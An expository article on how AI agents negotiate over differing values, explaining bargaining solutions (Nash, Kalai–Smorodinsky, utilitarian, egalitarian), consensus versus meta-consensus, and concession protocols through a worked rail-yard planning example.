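# Negotiation and consensus-seeking among AI agents that reason about each other's values

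## What does it mean for AI agents to negotiate over values?

In a negotiation, two or more parties who want different things try to settle on an outcome that all of them will accept. In research on multi-agent AI, the parties are software agents, which are programs that take in information and choose actions to pursue an objective. Most recent ones run on a large language model, which reads its instructions and the conversation so far and writes the next message. Some of these agents negotiate over prices or delivery dates. Others represent people who disagree about what matters, for example about how much weight a town should give to new homes versus open land.

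An AI agent "wants" something in the limited sense that it has a rule for scoring outcomes and acts to get a higher score. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which each agent is a language model whose instructions contain a private scoring rule. The agents exchange offers, counter-offers, acceptances, rejections and disclosures under a protocol that fixes whose turn it is and when the talks end. The result is either an agreed outcome or an impasse.

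Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave two-person bargaining its standard mathematical form, and computer scientists took up the subject in the 1990s. Albayaydh and Zhao point to Rosenschein and Zlotkin's 1994 classification of negotiation problems, and to a 1998 paper by Faratin, Sierra and Jennings with formulas for choosing the next offer based on the approaching deadline and the other side's behaviour. Agents of that generation exchanged structured bids, not ordinary language. Later systems did use language. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) lists a 2017 system that learned to bargain over bundles of items in dialogue, and a 2022 program from Meta that played the board game Diplomacy at a human level. From about 2023, researchers began giving general-purpose language models a role and a sheet of points and having them negotiate in plain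 text.

### The rail yard

Suppose a town must choose a plan for a disused rail yard. One agent represents residents who need housing, and another represents residents who want green space. Each agent scores four plans by how much better they are than leaving the yard as it is.

| Plan | Housing agent | Green-space agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the yard derelict | 0 | 0 |
| Towers | 12 | 2 |
| Mid-rise with a small park | 9 | 4 |
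| Low-rise with a large park | 6 | 5 |
| Mostly park | 2 | 6 |

Each column of numbers is a value function, which scores every possible outcome by how good it is for one agent. Economists call this a utility function. Nash showed that such a function exists for anyone whose preferences, including those over gambles, are consistent in certain ways, but that its units are arbitrary. Multiplying all of an agent's scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the preferences they represent, so the derelict yard can count as zero for both sides.

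That zero is each agent's walk-away value, which is what it gets if there is no agreement and so the least it will accept. The two walk-away values, (0, 0), form the disagreement point. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that an agreement needs everyone's consent, while any single party can bring about the disagreement point by refusing. A party with a good fallback can therefore rule out plans it would otherwise have accepted. If the green-space group could get a temporary meadow without anyone's agreement, and the meadow was worth 3 points to it, it would turn down the towers, which give it only 2.

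An outcome lies on the Pareto frontier if no available alternative makes one party better off without making another worse off. All four plans are on the frontier. The housing score falls at every step down the table from towers to mostly park (12, 9, 6, 2), while the green-space score rises (2, 4, 5, 6), so any switch between plans makes one agent worse off. A fifth plan scoring 8 for housing and 3 for green space would not be on the frontier, because mid-rise with a small park is better for both agents.

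Tossing a coin between towers and low-rise does not help either, because its average value of (9, 3.5) is slightly worse than the mid-rise plan's (9, 4). Efficiency rules out the derelict yard and the wasteful fifth plan, but choosing among the remaining four requires a further principle. Bargaining theorists have proposed several competing rules for picking a point on the frontier.

The plans can also be compared by joint value, the sum of what the parties gain from an agreement, but only if someone has fixed a common scale and can defend it. For the four plans the sums are 14, 13, 11 and 8, which puts the towers ahead. Doubling all the green-space agent's scores doesn't change its preferences, but the sums become 16, 17, 16 and 14, and the mid-rise plan wins. The same four plans lie on the frontier whatever units each agent uses.

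The table also shows more than either agent would normally know. Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's tastes. Without that assumption, each agent needs a partner model, an estimate of what the other party wants, believes and will accept. Mistakes in this model can make an agent miss acceptable deals. For example, if the housing agent wrongly thinks that the green-space agent will refuse anything below 5 points, it will never propose the mid-rise plan, even though the green-space agent would have accepted it.

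### Values and preferences

A preference ranks options, such as low-rise buildings above towers. A value is one of the considerations that produce the ranking, such as shelter or contact with nature. Two people can share a preference but hold different values, so an agent that has learned only its partner's preference may badly misjudge what the partner would accept in a new situation.

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, make the difference precise. They start with a list of values and a "grounding", which scores how well each option accords with each value. A person's value system is a set of weights on those values, adding up to one. The person's overall score for an option is the weighted sum of its scores, and these overall scores determine the person's preferences.

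Two neighbours might agree that towers rate 10 for shelter and 1 for nature, while the low-rise plan rates 4 and 7. One gives shelter a weight of 0.7 and nature 0.3, and so scores the towers at 7.3 and the low-rise plan at 4.9. The other reverses the weights and scores them at 3.7 and 6.1. They rank the plans in opposite order even though they agree about what each would deliver.

In real disputes, people often disagree about what a plan would deliver, too. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, treat a stated preference as the product of values and beliefs, and illustrate this with the Bloomfield Track, a contested road through World Heritage rainforest in northern Australia. They describe "Pragmatists", who put the local community first and wanted to keep the road open because they believed it served the community. "Preservationists" put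 the environment first and wanted the road closed because they believed it harmed the environment. "Optimists" also put the environment first, but they sided with the Pragmatists because they believed the road would help the environment, for instance by bringing tourists who would come to care about the forest.

An agent that recorded only "keep the road" would not distinguish Pragmatists from Optimists. But good evidence of damage to the forest should change the Optimists' position, while it might not change the Pragmatists'.

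Agents could simply tell each other their values. A short forum post, *Decomposing Negotiating Value Alignment between multiple agents*, splits this into two steps, in which the agents first convey the concepts they use and then how much they value the things those concepts pick out. A reply to the post objects that an agent can misreport its values so that the resulting bargain favours it. A partner model built from the other side's reports is therefore reliable only to the extent that the other side has reason to be truthful.

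### What the parties can trade

A plan for the rail yard combines several issues, such as building height, the location of the park and who pays for the clean-up. How much the parties can gain from talking depends on how their interests compare on each issue.

An issue is integrative when the parties want different things but care to different degrees, so they can trade it against another issue. Suppose getting its way on the number of homes is worth 8 points to the housing agent but only 2 to the green-space agent, and the stakes are reversed for the location of the park. Each agent gets 5 points if they split both issues evenly, but 8 if both give way on the issue they care about less.

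Nash gives an early example of this, in which Bill and Jack barter small possessions without money. In the bargain that Nash's theory selects, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gets the pen because it is worth 10 to him and 1 to Jack, and he keeps his box because it is worth 4 to him and 1 to Jack. Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5.

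Distributive issues offer no such gains, because whatever one side wins the other loses. One example is who pays the clean-up bill. Choosing among the four rail-yard plans is also partly distributive, because once the parties have reached the frontier, any further gain for one comes at the other's expense.

On a compatible issue, both sides want the same thing. Both groups might want a footpath to the station, for example, and they would only have to notice this to agree. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-replicated finding that human negotiators often assume a conflict even where their interests coincide, an error known as the incompatibility bias.

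Li and colleagues built all these types into a test for language-model agents. Each scenario, framed as a job offer or a supply contract, has five issues with five possible settings each. Two issues are integrative, one is distributive, one is compatible, and one matters little to either side. Each agent sees only its own sheet of points. The researchers can score all 3,125 possible packages and find the exact frontier, which lets them measure how much value a deal left unclaimed. They couldn't do this for a real town, because no one has the residents' point sheets.

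### Bargaining, deliberation and voting

Elster (2009), in *Les décisions collectives*, argues that groups have exactly three elementary ways of reaching a decision: arguing, negotiating and voting. Elster calls them elementary because each can produce a decision without the others. Two people haggling at a flea market, for example, can agree on a price without debating or voting.

In bargaining, the parties trade concessions without changing what they want. The housing agent might drop the towers if the green-space agent drops its demand for a large park, and both would still score the plans as before. According to *Explicating Social Action* (Eriksen, 2009), a critical study of Elster's work, the result depends on the credibility of threats and promises that the parties could carry out outside the negotiation. Elster's example is the US constitutional convention of 1787, where the small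 states won equal representation in the Senate by threatening to leave.

Deliberation is an exchange of reasons, and it may change what the parties want. *The Market and the Forum* (Elster, 1986) sets out the case for it, which rests on two premises. The first is that speakers in a public debate cannot defend a proposal merely by saying that it suits them, and have to appeal to something others could accept. The second is that people who keep talking this way eventually come to care about the common good. Elster treats the second premise as a claim about psychology, and it is clearly the shakier of the two. If the green-space agent shows that towers would shade a school playground, and the housing group cares about the school, the housing agent's 12 for the towers may drop to 8. That would change the table, and the towers would no longer be on the frontier.

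Deliberation need not lead to the middle ground. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe a citizens' jury of twelve that considered five options for a road, the Bloomfield Track. At the start, no option was the first choice of more than four jurors. By the end, seven wanted to close the road, one of the extreme options.

Voting takes preferences as they stand and combines them by a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* covers the study of such rules. If 60 of 100 residents rank the towers first, a majority vote selects the towers, even if those 60 prefer them only mildly and the other 40 object strongly. Elster notes that standard social choice theory uses only rankings, so it leaves out how strongly people feel.

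Most real decisions mix the three, and observers struggle to tell them apart because a party can present its interest as a principle. An AI agent whose instructions contain a fixed sheet of points can write paragraphs of principled reasons, but if it follows those instructions, nothing it hears will change the sheet, so it is still bargaining. To deliberate, it would need beliefs or weights that an argument could revise. That creates a problem for a delegate agent, one that acts for a particular person or group, because after a good discussion with other agents it may hold a position that the people it acts for have never considered.

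### Compromise, consensus and meta-consensus

A compromise is a settlement in which the parties accept less than they hoped for. The mid-rise with a small park would be a compromise because it is neither agent's first choice. Consensus means that all parties agree on one option, whatever their reasons. If both agents accept the mid-rise plan, they have reached a compromise and a consensus.

Parties can reach such a consensus without changing their values, beliefs or first choices. Dryzek and Niemeyer give the example of a mediator who brings environmentalists and developers to an agreement on "responsible development". The environmentalists may have signed only because they expected irresponsible development otherwise.

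Meta-consensus is agreement on which considerations matter and how they bear on the options, without agreement on the choice. In the rail yard example, both agents might accept that homes and open land are legitimate concerns, that the towers provide the most homes and the least park, and that they disagree about how much of the site to build on. They could still back different plans. *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) holds that authentic deliberation should produce meta-consensus.

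Consensus can be hard to reach. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe talks on HIV policy in Colorado among 60 to 70 people, including gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who campaigned against gay rights. The activists wanted to treat AIDS as a public health issue, while the fundamentalists saw it as entirely a moral one. Everyone wanted less suffering and death, but this did not break the deadlock. The talks progressed after each side realised it would not change the other's values. They then agreed in writing that prevention methods should suit a range of moral perspectives, and each side consented to measures it still found objectionable.

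*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) applies the distinction to groups of language models. A group can reach either consensus or meta-consensus without the other. A question like the rail yard has no correct answer to check the result against, so agreement among several agents is weak evidence that they reasoned well. They may have started with similar views because they share a model or similar training data, in which case the agreement is an artificial consensus that depends little on the values the agents were supposed to represent.

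## What makes a compromise between different values fair?

Four rules for choosing among efficient outcomes come up repeatedly in research on bargaining and AI agents, and they don't all give the same result for the rail yard.

### Four rules

Let h be the housing agent's gain over its walk-away value, and g the green-space agent's. The utilitarian rule selects the plan with the largest sum, h + g, regardless of how that sum is divided between the agents. The egalitarian rule selects the plan with the largest min(h, g), the smaller of the two gains. Nash's rule selects the plan with the largest product, h × g.

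*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposed an alternative to Nash's rule in which both agents get the same share of their best possible gain. If H and G are the most that each agent could gain from any plan the other would accept, and h and g are the agents' actual gains, the rule selects the plan where h/H = g/G. If no plan achieves this exactly, the rule selects the closest one.

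| Plan | Gains (h, g) | Sum | Smaller gain | Product | Shares of best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towers | 12, 2 | 14 | 2 | 24 | 100%, 33% |
| Mid-rise with a small park | 9, 4 | 13 | 4 | 36 | 75%, 67% |
| Low-rise with a large park | 6, 5 | 11 | 5 | 30 | 50%, 83% |
| Mostly park | 2, 6 | 8 | 2 | 12 | 17%, 100% |

The utilitarian rule picks the towers, and the egalitarian rule picks the low-rise plan. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both pick the mid-rise.

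The product responds to proportional changes. Moving from the towers to the mid-rise cuts the housing agent's gain by a quarter but doubles the green-space agent's, so the product rises. Moving from the mid-rise to the low-rise cuts the housing agent's gain by a third and raises the green-space agent's by only a quarter, so the product falls. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) places three of the rules on a single scale of aversion to inequality, with the sum at zero, the egalitarian rule at infinity, and the Nash product in between.

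### The axioms behind them

Nash did not start from the product. He wrote down conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet, and proved that only the product meets them all:

- No available outcome is better for both parties.
- If the parties' positions are mirror images of each other, they gain equally.
- Changing the units of one party's value function does not change the outcome.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen does not change the outcome either. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.

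The rail yard example shows how the proof works. Because units are arbitrary, we can divide the housing agent's gains by 9 and the green-space agent's by 4, which turns the mid-rise plan into (1, 1). The two gains now add up to 2 for the mid-rise and to less than 2 for every other plan (1.83 for the towers, 1.92 for the low-rise and 1.72 for mostly park). All of these plans therefore fit inside a larger, imaginary set of outcomes that is symmetrical and in which no pair of gains adds up to more than 2. In that set, efficiency and symmetry leave only (1, 1). Removing the imaginary outcomes leaves (1, 1) available, so by the last condition it must still be the choice.

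Kalai and Smorodinsky rejected that last condition. Suppose the council removes the towers from the list. Nash's rule still selects the mid-rise, since it hadn't selected the towers before. But the most the housing agent can get has dropped from 12 to 9, and the mid-rise gives it all 9.

If the parties can use lotteries, as these theorems assume, the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome was originally an 80% chance of the mid-rise and a 20% chance of the low-rise, which gives each agent 70% of its best gain. Without the towers, the chance of the low-rise rises from 20% to two-thirds. Whether that is fair depends on whether giving up an outcome the other side would never have accepted counts as a concession.

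Nash's rule has an odd feature too, in that an agent can end up worse off when a plan is improved for its benefit. Suppose an architect raises the low-rise plan's value to the housing agent from 6 to 7.5, with no change for the green-space agent. The product for that plan rises to 37.5, just above the mid-rise's 36, so Nash's rule switches to the low-rise plan and the housing agent drops from 9 points to 7.5. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule with lotteries, both agents would gain slightly from the same improvement.

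*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) compares the four rules on such properties. All four are efficient and impartial between the parties, but they differ on the rest.

| Rule | Ignores each agent's units | Ignores removal of unchosen options | Better options leave nobody worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | No | Yes | No |
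| Egalitarian | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nash product | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Yes | No | Yes, if each agent's best possible gain stays the same |

### Comparing one agent's points with another's

The column on units matters most for agents that represent people. Doubling the green-space agent's points only changes the units, but it alters two of the four verdicts.

| Rule | Original points | Green-space points doubled |
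|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Towers (14) | Mid-rise (17) |
| Egalitarian | Low-rise (smaller gain 5) | Mid-rise (smaller gain 8) |
| Nash product | Mid-rise (36) | Mid-rise (72) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Mid-rise (75%, 67%) | Mid-rise (75%, 67%) |

When scores are summed, larger numbers count as a stronger interest, so the green-space agent gets a plan it likes better. Under the egalitarian rule, they make the agent look well off already, so it gets a plan it likes less. In both cases, what the town builds depends on an arbitrary choice of units, and each agent has a reason to misreport its scores.

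Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, traces the split to two views of what utility numbers mean. Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, they have no meaning outside one person's preferences. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules require them to measure something real that can be compared between people, such as willingness to pay. Willingness to pay has a drawback in a town, because richer residents can pay more for the same benefit.

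Rules that need no common scale discard information that most people would consider relevant. Suppose the housing agent represents families in temporary accommodation, and the green-space agent represents people who would mildly enjoy a nicer walk. Nash's rule would select the same plan if the walkers cared desperately, because it ignores the units of each side's utility and, with them, the difference in intensity between the two groups. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, notes that bargainers have to decide how badly they want something as well as what they want, and that comparisons between them can aim at efficiency or at equity.

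Payments between the parties can remove the conflict. If each point were worth £1, the town could build the towers and the housing group could pay the other side £5 of its £12 gain, leaving each side with £7. That outcome has the largest sum, minimum and product of gains, and it gives each side the same fraction of its best possible gain. Nash observed that when bargainers who barter also have a common currency, they make the trade with the largest total profit and split it equally.

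Many disputes over values can't be settled with money. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, cites psychological research suggesting that offering people money to give up a "sacred value" makes them less willing to compromise. They are more open to trading it for a concession on another sacred value.

### Merging two value functions into one

If two groups have a single AI system act for both of them, instead of sending two agents to bargain, the system needs one objective. The economist John Harsanyi proposed a weighted sum, w × (housing score) + (1 − w) × (green-space score), where w is a number between 0 and 1. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that if the parties hold the same beliefs and lotteries are available, an outcome is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises such a sum for some w.

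On the original rail-yard scores, the towers win if w is above 0.4, the mid-rise if it is between 0.25 and 0.4, the low-rise if it is between 0.2 and 0.25, and the plan that is mostly park if it is below 0.2. Deciding which plan is fair therefore means deciding which w is fair, and the theorem doesn't settle that. Critch points out that a system which serves one party and disregards the other is also Pareto-optimal.

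Fixed weights stop being efficient when the parties disagree about facts. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. No fixed pair of weights would make the robot give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Yet both prefer this policy to splitting the cake, because each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from it instead of 20.

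Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal system must, in general, evaluate each party's interests using that party's own beliefs, and multiply each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to what the system then observed. Weight therefore shifts over time towards whoever predicted better.

Suppose the town will count its population before it builds. The housing group thinks there is an 80% chance of growth, and the green-space group thinks there is an 80% chance of decline. They start with w at one third, which selects the mid-rise. If the count shows growth, the weights become 1/3 × 0.8 for housing and 2/3 × 0.2 for green space, so w rises to two thirds and the system builds the towers. If it shows decline, w falls to one ninth and the yard becomes mostly park.

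By its own forecast, the housing group expects 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10 points from this arrangement, compared with 9 from a guaranteed mid-rise. The green-space group expects 5.2 compared with 4, so both groups would accept the arrangement.

Desai, Critch and Russell built a small agent of this kind in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018). The agent moved around a simulated frozen lake with two possible destinations, one for each of its owners. One owner believed that every move would succeed, and the other believed that the agent would slip on a fifth of them. In a world without slipping, the agent first headed for the second owner's destination, then turned towards the first owner's after eight successful moves in a row.

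The researchers also estimated the losing owner's expected reward at each step. It stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. In a world where the agent could slip, a single slip was enough to end the first owner's hope of reward. Desai and colleagues note that a party in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating.

This would be a serious problem for a town. The groups accept the deal only because each thinks the other is mistaken, so one of them will be disappointed. Residents who forecast the population badly will still live next to the rail yard, and it is hard to see why they should have less say over it. The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, they would do better to look at the evidence together before betting on who is right.

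### Does bargaining reward power?

The Nash, egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules all measure each party's gain over its walk-away value, so a party with a better fallback gets a better deal. Maximizing the sum of the parties' values is less sensitive to walk-away values, because they only determine which plans are acceptable.

A group's fallback can change which option Nash's rule selects, even if nobody's needs change. If the green-space group can fall back on the temporary meadow, worth 3 points to it, its gains are 1 from the mid-rise, 2 from the low-rise and 3 from mostly park. The products become 9, 12 and 6, so Nash's rule selects the low-rise instead of the mid-rise. If the housing group had a fallback instead, worth 7 points to it, the products would be 10 for the towers and 8 for the mid-rise, and the towers would win.

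Tomasik describes this problem in an essay about factions that compete to control the future. One faction wants to preserve wild ecosystems, and the other wants to reduce the suffering of wild animals, even if this means eliminating most habitats. Each side scores total victory at 100 and total defeat at 0, and they fight if they can't agree. If the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning, the expected score from fighting would be 80 for them and 20 for the animal advocates. With the range of compromises that Tomasik assumes, the Nash solution gives the ecologists about 88 and the animal advocates about 34. If the two sides were evenly matched, it would give the ecologists about 63 and the animal advocates about 61. Tomasik concludes that compromise is weighted by power ("might makes right") and that there seems to be no way around this.

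This conclusion is in tension with a common argument for agreement-based approaches to AI. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) recommends that parties with different values work out shared principles through a fair process, because this prevents one party from imposing its view. If bargaining strength decides the terms, a party with a better walk-away value can still impose much of its view.

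Critch replies that an agreement has to be attractive enough for the parties to join. If two countries can't agree on how a shared AI system should treat them, they will build separate, competing systems, and it will no longer matter whose values the shared one ought to serve. A scheme that gave a powerful country less than it could get alone would protect nobody, because that country would leave.

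The reply is convincing for countries, which can walk away. It is much less convincing in a town, where neither group can take the rail yard elsewhere. If they don't reach an agreement, the outcome depends largely on planning law, property rights and who can withstand a long delay. Public authorities can change some of these things. A mediator could also measure gains from a baseline that the community regards as fair, such as a guaranteed minimum of both housing and open space, instead of from what each side could get by holding out. The parties would need to agree on the baseline, or someone with authority would have to impose it.

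Philosophers have long used bargaining theory to think about fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) credits Richard Braithwaite with the first formal attempt, a 1954 lecture that applied Nash's bargaining problem to fair division. But Nash himself took the symmetry condition to express only equal bargaining skill, which is different from equal moral claims.

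### When agents disagree about fairness

Even agents that all want to be fair can fail to agree. If the housing agent follows the utilitarian rule and the green-space agent follows the egalitarian rule, the first will insist on the towers and the second on the low-rise, and each can defend its position with an impartial principle. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement and expect it to arise when companies train their negotiating systems separately.

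The basic example is a version of a classic game in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. If both choose Bach, they get 4 and 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, they get nothing. The utilitarian rule selects Bach, with a total of 5, and the egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky. Nash's rule selects a coin toss that both can see, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average and the largest product, 4.5.

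Such principles can still rule out some demands. Suppose the only efficient outcomes were (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second has a lower total, more inequality and a worse result for whoever gets least, so the researchers argue that no impartial rule would support a player who insisted on it.

Researchers trained agents separately with two learning methods designed to produce cooperation, then paired them up. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the pairs usually cooperated. In bargaining games, they did slightly worse when both agents followed the same fairness rule and much worse when the agents followed different ones. In one of these games, an agent treated its partner's different idea of fairness as cheating and punished the partner.

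The proposed remedy is an agent that accepts several fairness rules. It starts with one, checks whether its partner is following a different rule on the agent's list, and if so picks again from the list. In the concert game, the agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no rule in common.

But flexible agents are easy to exploit. An agent willing to follow either the utilitarian rule or one that penalises inequality ends up following whichever rule a stubborn partner insists on. In the rail yard, that would reward the side whose agent claimed to recognise only one conception of fairness. The experiments also gave every agent full knowledge of its partner's payoffs, whereas real negotiators would find it harder to tell whether a partner sincerely holds a principle or invokes it because it is convenient.

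### Which rule do people find fair?

None of the axioms can show which rule people would accept. Moore and colleagues tested this by asking American adults to advise an imaginary health department. Each participant saw three proposals affecting three equally large groups and chose the "best compromise". Depending on the version, the proposals cut waiting times, travel times or the cost of a visit, or added years of life.

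For example, one proposal would cut the cost of a visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two, while another would cut it by $51 for all three groups. The first has the larger sum of savings (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

In the main set of scenarios, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101. For cases where the sum and the product favored different proposals, the researchers collected 216 responses under each of four conditions. When participants saw only numbers, 116 responses matched the product and 37 matched the sum. When they also saw charts, between 145 and 165 matched the product and between 24 and 38 matched the sum. A clear majority still chose the product when the chart showed the sum as an area, which should have helped the utilitarian rule.

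Participants also preferred the product to the egalitarian rule. The researchers then compared the product with a sum minus a penalty for inequality, and the product did better at every penalty size where the two gave different results.

The result is strong, but the choice of benefits probably exaggerates it. Benefits could only be 1, 51 or 101, so the utilitarian proposal, which has the highest sum, can differ from the one with the highest product only if it gives at least one group the minimum of 1. People may have been rejecting plans that give some group almost nothing, which is a simpler idea than multiplying gains. However, the same trend appeared in a second set of scenarios, with benefits drawn from the whole range between 1 and 101.

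The scenarios also gave all groups the same size and the same walk-away value, so the study doesn't show what people think when one side has more power. The rules often give the same answer anyway. In data from the Moral Machine, a large survey about dilemmas for self-driving cars, Moore and colleagues found that the sum and the product led to different answers in only 89 of 12,600 cases.

The researchers put the same questions to language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But in the main scenarios where both rules recommended the same proposal, GPT-4 chose it more often than chance only when the researchers had described the product, whereas people given charts usually chose it. GPT-4 did better on the second set of scenarios, while smaller models stayed close to chance. GPT-4's apparent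 preference for the product is therefore poor evidence that it was weighing the groups' interests as people do.

Those models are now old, but more recent ones have not closed the gap. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) compares how people and language models judge the fairness of divided resources, in stories about pirates, siblings, competitors and refugees. The models agree with people most when someone's share is extremely small or extremely large, which is also where people agree most with one another. Models and people agree substantially less about shares in between, and neither larger models nor stronger reasoning reliably fixes this.

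The researchers also trained two models on human judgments. The models mostly learned to repeat the most common answer, even though people's views of what is fair vary. Such a model would be a poor judge of a contested compromise, because the minority's view of fairness is part of what the parties have to settle.

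## By what procedures do agents reach agreement, and can they be gamed?

A fairness rule picks an outcome from a table of everyone's scores. Negotiating agents rarely have that table, so they need to reach a settlement by exchanging offers. Researchers distinguish the protocol, the set of moves open to each agent at each point, from the strategy, how an agent chooses among them. The housing and green-space groups could agree on a protocol, but each would choose its strategy in private.

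### Taking turns

In the simplest protocol, two agents take turns proposing a division. The agent who receives a proposal either accepts it, which ends the talks, or rejects it and makes the next one. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, worked out how two rational players would divide a pie of size 1 if slices lost value with each round of delay. Each round multiplies a slice's value by δ1 for player 1 and by δ2 for player 2. A patient player has a δ close to 1.

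Let x be the share player 1 keeps when proposing, and y the share player 2 keeps when proposing. Player 2 accepts any offer of at least δ2 × y, the value of waiting a round and then proposing. Player 1 therefore offers exactly that and keeps x = 1 − δ2 × y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − δ1 × x. Substituting one equation into the other gives x = (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2).

If both players have a δ of 0.9, whoever goes first gets about 0.53 of the pie. If player 2's δ falls to 0.8, player 1 gets about 0.71 by going first. Patience matters more than the first move here, because player 2 would get only about 0.36 even by going first. As both players become very patient, the advantage of going first disappears and the shares approach one half each, which is also the split Nash's rule gives when both value the pie in the same way.

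Ray (2006) explains in *Binding Agreements I* that the prediction is this definite because it excludes empty threats. Suppose player 2 announces that it will refuse anything below 0.8. If player 1 believes this, it has to give in, and the same kind of threat would support any other division. But suppose player 1 offers 0.75. If player 2 refuses, it must wait a round for 0.8, which is worth only 0.72 to a player with a δ of 0.9. Player 2 would do better to accept, so player 1 can ignore the threat.

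Rubinstein also considered players who lose a fixed amount in each round of talks, and found a much more lopsided result. If player 1 loses less per round than player 2, it gets the whole pie, however small the difference. If it loses more, it gets only as much as player 2 loses in one round. In a planning dispute, a housing association that pays interest on the site every month would be in a weak position against volunteers who lose little by waiting, whatever the merits of either side's plans.

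With three or more players, the theory no longer predicts a single outcome. Ray shows that three players whose δ is above one half can sustain many divisions, including wasteful ones, because they can arrange for anyone who departs from the expected division to get nothing. Adding the landowner to the rail-yard talks would create this problem.

*Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues, 2017) describes protocols for larger groups. In one, each agent, on its turn, can make a new bid, accept the latest one or walk away. In another, all the agents make bids and then vote on them.

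### Conceding step by step

In the monotonic concession protocol, both agents make proposals at the same time, usually starting with their own favourites. In each later round, an agent can either repeat its proposal or concede by making a new one that the other agent prefers. The talks succeed when at least one agent finds the other's proposal as good as its own, or better. They fail if neither agent concedes in a round.

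The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen suggested a rule in 1930 for deciding who should concede. Each agent calculates what it would lose by accepting the other's proposal, as a fraction of what it would lose if the talks collapsed. The agent with the smaller fraction concedes enough that the other side has to concede next.

| Round | Housing proposes | Green space proposes | Housing's fraction | Green space's fraction | Who concedes |
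|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Towers (12, 2) | Mostly park (2, 6) | (12 − 2)/12 = 0.83 | (6 − 2)/6 = 0.67 | Green space |
| 2 | Towers (12, 2) | Low-rise (6, 5) | (12 − 6)/12 = 0.50 | (5 − 2)/5 = 0.60 | Housing |
| 3 | Mid-rise (9, 4) | Low-rise (6, 5) | (9 − 6)/9 = 0.33 | (5 − 4)/5 = 0.20 | Green space |

After the third round, the green-space agent accepts the mid-rise plan, which is also the plan that Nash's rule selects.

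*Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) explains this match with a little algebra. Each agent's fraction is 1 minus the ratio of its score for the other agent's plan to its score for its own plan. Rearranging the comparison shows that the agent with the smaller fraction always has the current proposal with the smaller product of gains. In round 1 the products were 24 for the towers and 12 for mostly park, so green space had to concede. In round 2 they were 24 for the towers and 30 for green space's new plan, so housing had to concede. The concessions can stop only at a plan with the largest product.

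The economist John Harsanyi interpreted the fraction as the highest risk of collapse that an agent should be willing to run. If the other side refuses with probability p, the housing agent can expect (1 − p) × 12 points from insisting on the towers. Accepting mostly park would give it 2 points for certain, so insisting is better as long as p is below 0.83.

This procedure has a weakness at the end. Suppose the low-rise plan were worth 6 to green space instead of 5. In round 3, both products would be 36 and both fractions one third, so under Zeuthen's rule both agents should concede. Each would do better if only the other conceded, but if neither did, the yard would stay derelict. Endriss notes that agents can deal with this by choosing at random whether to concede, but then they sometimes fail to reach an efficient agreement.

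A simpler protocol avoids the problem. Each agent submits one plan, and the system adopts the one with the larger product of the two agents' scores. An agent can do no better than to submit the plan it likes most among those with the largest product, so in the rail yard both would submit the mid-rise. But calculating the products requires knowing both agents' scores. Under Zeuthen's rule, each agent also needs the other's scores to work out whose turn it is to concede, though it needs only its own to check that the other's latest move was a concession.

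With three or more agents, "concession" becomes ambiguous. If the housing agent switches from towers to mid-rise, that helps the green-space agent but may hurt a landowner who would be paid per flat. Endriss compares seven definitions. If a concession has to be better for every other agent, cheating is easy to detect because anyone who is worse off can object, but the agents can reach a point where nobody can make a legal concession. If a concession only has to raise the sum of the other agents' scores, someone always has a legal move, but no agent can check the sum from its own scores. Endriss also found three-agent examples in which natural extensions of Zeuthen's rule get stuck, or end at a plan that doesn't have the largest product of the agents' scores.

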